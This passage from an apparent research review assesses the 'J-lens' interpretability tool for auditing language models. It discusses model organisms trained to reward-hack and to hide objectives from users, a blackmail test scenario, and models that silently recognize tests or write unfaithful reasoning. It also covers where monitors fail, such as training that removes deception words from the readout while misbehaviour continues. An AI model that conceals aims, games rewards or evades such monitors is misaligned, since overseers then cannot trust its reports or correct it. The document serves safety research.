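However, the words were already common after training on the synthetic documents alone, before reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat. They became more frequent with reinforcement learning and less frequent with safety training. The readout may therefore reflect what the model has read about cheating as well as any disposition to cheat. A more informative control would be a model that had read the same documents but then learned to solve the tasks honestly. If the same words appeared in its readout, an auditor couldn't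 use them to tell an honest model from a dishonest one.

The other model organism comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). During training, a reward model scores a language model's answers. Marks and colleagues taught their model that reward models have biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit these biases while hiding this aim from users.

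The Anthropic researchers read the lens at the start of the model's answer and checked whether "reward" or "bias" was in the top 25. Their prompts included a neutral question ("What is 17 times 23?"), a request that touched on one of the biases (a recipe for banana bread) and questions about the model itself. Both words appeared consistently in all three groups, most often on prompts related to the biases. In the baseline, neither appeared on any prompt. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the flawed model at the same positions.

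This is a clean result, but the researchers knew which words to look for. The rest of the list was mostly words such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and an auditor who wasn't looking for "reward" might have overlooked it. An auditor could address this by using half of the prompts to rank all words by how much more often they appear in the suspect model than in the control, then testing the top few on the other half. The comparison with the logit lens covers only two words in one model, so it doesn't show that the logit lens would miss hidden aims in general.

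### What ordinary training adds to the readout

The choice of control model matters because harmless training also changes the readout. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model with its post-trained version on a message from a user who took Tylenol and reports that the pain is gone. At the word "is", the post-trained model's readout included "safe" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg. The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

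The same pattern appeared in small sets of prompts about bereavement, other dangers, and choosing an answer without revealing it yet. The base model often gave similar answers, but the relevant words typically entered its readout only after it had started answering. An auditor who used the base model as a control would therefore find many differences unrelated to misbehaviour.

When the researchers told the post-trained model to play one of 40 characters, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of its turn, but they didn't when it spoke as Claude. "Fictional" was also one of the words treated as a sign that the model had recognized a test, so a test that assigns the model a character could make the word rank highly even if the model took the situation to be real.

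Post-training can also produce reactions that don't show in the model's text. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began its answer with the option it disliked. Right after the choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, much more so than in the base model or in control conditions. Yet in 88 percent of cases, the model went on to argue for the disliked option. Auditors hope to find unspoken objections like this, but the researchers didn't ablate "BUT" to test whether it had any effect.

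Reflection training deliberately changes the readout. In the fabricated-bug test, ablating the ethical words undid most of the improvement in Haiku 4.5's honesty. The test used 27 long transcripts with five summaries each. Most of the gain came from the model openly admitting the fabrication in its summaries, whereas in earlier summaries it had left the fabrication for a careful reader to notice.

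The control in that experiment is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose the 176 ablated words from those that training had strengthened most. These words were weaker in the original model, so it isn't surprising that removing them didn't change its score. Ablating other words that training had strengthened equally would be a fairer comparison. The experiment also gives auditors reason to be cautious about reassuring words in a readout. "Honest" can appear because someone trained the model to talk about honesty, and only a test of behaviour can show whether the model also acts honestly.

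### Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its safety test results are misleading. System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, typically estimate how often a model recognizes tests by having another language model search its written reasoning for statements about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* explains that these rates are only a lower bound, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. According to the system card for Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute found that the model recognized 45.5 percent of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent. The written reasoning alone would have suggested that the newer model was less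 aware of tests.

The Anthropic researchers used the J-lens to score transcript positions for silent recognition of a test. They took the average log-probability that the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar", and averaged the result over the workspace layers. They compared the score with an earlier pipeline based on natural-language autoencoders, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts for such recognition. A flagged position scored higher than an unflagged one 85.3 percent of the time.

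Even with that apparent accuracy, most flags would be false, because the autoencoder pipeline marked so few positions. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of the unmarked positions would catch about 44 percent of the marked ones. Across all 94,000 positions, this would give about 86 correct flags and 4,700 false ones. Even the correct flags would only match the pipeline's labels, which can themselves be wrong.

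Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the average score on all eleven test suites checked, and the drop was significant for eight of them. In a separate comparison, twelve of sixteen test suites had a higher average score than ordinary coding sessions, but only ten had a higher average than ordinary conversations with Claude. The score therefore responds to how artificial a prompt looks, but it doesn't cleanly separate tests from real use.

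*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides an independent test with a label for every prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed nearly all discussion of tests and the sign from the model's reasoning. Telling the model that it was being evaluated made the sign much more common on most benchmarks, and telling it that it wasn't reduced the share of answers with the sign to below 1 percent.

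They then tried to predict the sign from activations, using methods fitted on the original Qwen model. The table shows each method's best version at the last position before the model starts to reason. The scores use the same scale as the 85.3 percent above, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Benchmark | J-lens | Linear probe | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
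| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens has the highest median, but the researchers conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The figures are also somewhat inflated. The J-lens column shows the best of 22 ways of scoring the readout, so part of its lead may come from having more attempts than the ten probes. The BBH results are weak evidence for any method, because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the sign with a score of 0.973.

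The test may still be unfair to the J-lens because the sign mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. The sign has a weak negative association with the original model's remarks about a questioner's intent, such as a suspicion that someone is checking whether it will misbehave. In agentic scenarios like the blackmail test, the model almost never produced the sign, even when told that it was being evaluated. We therefore can't judge from the low scores how well the lens detects the kind of recognition that mattered in the blackmail test.

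The system cards this study cites date from February to June 2026, before Anthropic published the J-lens. They relied on more than written reasoning, since one of the study's probes comes from the April card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's own J-lens case studies use transcripts from its audits of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but none shows a readout being used to decide whether to release a model. The researchers suggest using the lens to flag transcripts for review, which is sensible at these error rates because a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time. Using a low score to certify that a model doesn't recognize tests would be much riskier.

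### Checking written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can also omit something that influenced its answer. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used J-lens vectors to build a detector for such unfaithful reasoning. One of their test sets, BonaFide, contains questions with a misleading hint and answers that follow it. The reasoning counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, and as unfaithful if it omits the hint or attributes the answer to an invented source. In four other sets, experts had judged whether the reasoning supported the answer.

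Wang and colleagues divided each piece of reasoning into five phases and averaged the activations in each phase at each layer. For questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful example, they compared the averages and identified the words whose J-lens vectors pointed toward the faithful examples. A simple classifier then used three kinds of measurement: how strongly these words registered at each layer and phase, how strongly each word registered overall, and whether the pattern kept changing in the same direction.

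They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful examples. Over the five sets, it was 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best other methods. That leaves an error rate of about one in four. Results ranged from 0.884 on BonaFide to 0.621 on biomedical questions, both with Llama. A classifier trained on one of the expert-judged sets kept 88 to 90 percent of its accuracy when applied to another.

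The main limitation is that the classifier mostly reads activations from a model that didn't write the reasoning. Wang and colleagues fed finished reasoning to Qwen or Llama, but other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written most of it. The activations show how Qwen or Llama represents the text, and they can't contain information that the original model had but left out. The most informative words on BonaFide included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess", which suggests that the classifier partly detects a style of reasoning that stays close to the question.

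The comparison also doesn't show how much the J-lens contributed, because the new classifier used many layers and five phases, while the activation probes it outperformed read a single layer. A classifier with the same layers and phases but without the lens would show whether the vocabulary directions help. Testing for concealed reasoning would also require reading the activations of the model that wrote the text, while it was writing.

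### Checking what a model believes

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, use the lens to examine a different kind of honesty. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to treat any statement in a marked field of its prompt as true, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. On simple questions about statements it had not seen in training, the share of answers that followed the statement without citing the prompt as its source rose from 9% to 86%. But a model can act on a statement while still representing it as false. Roger works at Anthropic and Sutradhar is a fellow there, so this test isn't independent of the company.

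The researchers measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", along with Chinese equivalents, appeared in the middle layers as the model processed an answer based on the statement. In the original model, these words were much more prominent with a false statement than with no statement. In the fine-tuned model, they were about as prominent with a false statement in the marked field as with a true one.

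Sutradhar and Roger used a single lens, fitted on the original model, for all versions. Fine-tuning might have moved the concept of falsehood to directions that this lens can't read. But they also trained separate models to believe one false fact each, and the same lens still showed words for falsehood when these models processed a different false fact, which makes such a shift less likely.

But the fine-tuned model also showed fewer of these words for false statements outside the marked field, where it had not been trained to accept them. The training may therefore have weakened the model's general tendency to represent statements as false, as well as making it accept particular ones. The result is a difference between averages, so we can't infer from it how often the readout would be wrong about a single answer.

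The model's behaviour is another reason for caution. When a user said twice that the statement was wrong, the fine-tuned model abandoned it more often than models trained on that one fact. Sutradhar and Roger conclude only that the lens found no sign that the model regards the statement as false. This is consistent with the model having no settled opinion and going along with whatever it was told last.

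### Why a clean readout doesn't clear a model

A clean readout is less reassuring the more flawed models the method would miss. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the method detects 60 percent of such models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. A clean readout would lower the probability only to about 4.5 percent. Nobody knows these rates for a real model, because the published detections are of flaws that researchers planted and knew how to look for.

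In the reward-hacking model, the J-lens gave no signal at any stage of training on prompts that didn't involve coding, so an auditor who read only ordinary conversations would have found nothing. A behaviour the model has practised often enough might also bypass the J-space, as breaking lines at a fixed width does. For this reason, the Anthropic researchers do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

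The vocabulary also limits what a readout can show. In the blackmail scenario, the J-lens could show only "black", which a search for "blackmail" would miss. The template lens found the whole word, and the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". A plan that takes a sentence to describe is even harder to recognize from a list of single words.

An automated auditor can draw too strong a conclusion when a readout lacks the expected words. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 used readouts to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. With the J-lens, it did about as well as with natural-language autoencoders on four transcripts and worse on the other two. In one of those two, a user writes in English about drinking vodka at night, and the model replies in Russian. According to the autoencoders, the model represented the user as Russian before it reached "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian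 words there, and the auditor concluded that the model had no such representation. The answers treated as correct came from work with the autoencoders, so we can't be sure that the auditor was wrong. But it should have reported only that it found no evidence of the representation.

Training can also make a readout look cleaner without removing the problem. In the reward-hacking model, safety training reduced the number of deception words in the readout, but the model still misbehaved on agentic coding tasks. That training didn't target the readout. If developers instead rewarded a model for keeping "fake" and "secretly" out of its J-space, it might learn to be honest, or it might learn to represent the same plan through other words or outside the J-space. Sutradhar and Roger had a similar problem when they rewarded their model for not mentioning the source of a statement. They acknowledge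 that it could have learned to do this without believing the statement any more deeply. Developers who want to keep using the J-lens as a check therefore have good reason not to train against it.
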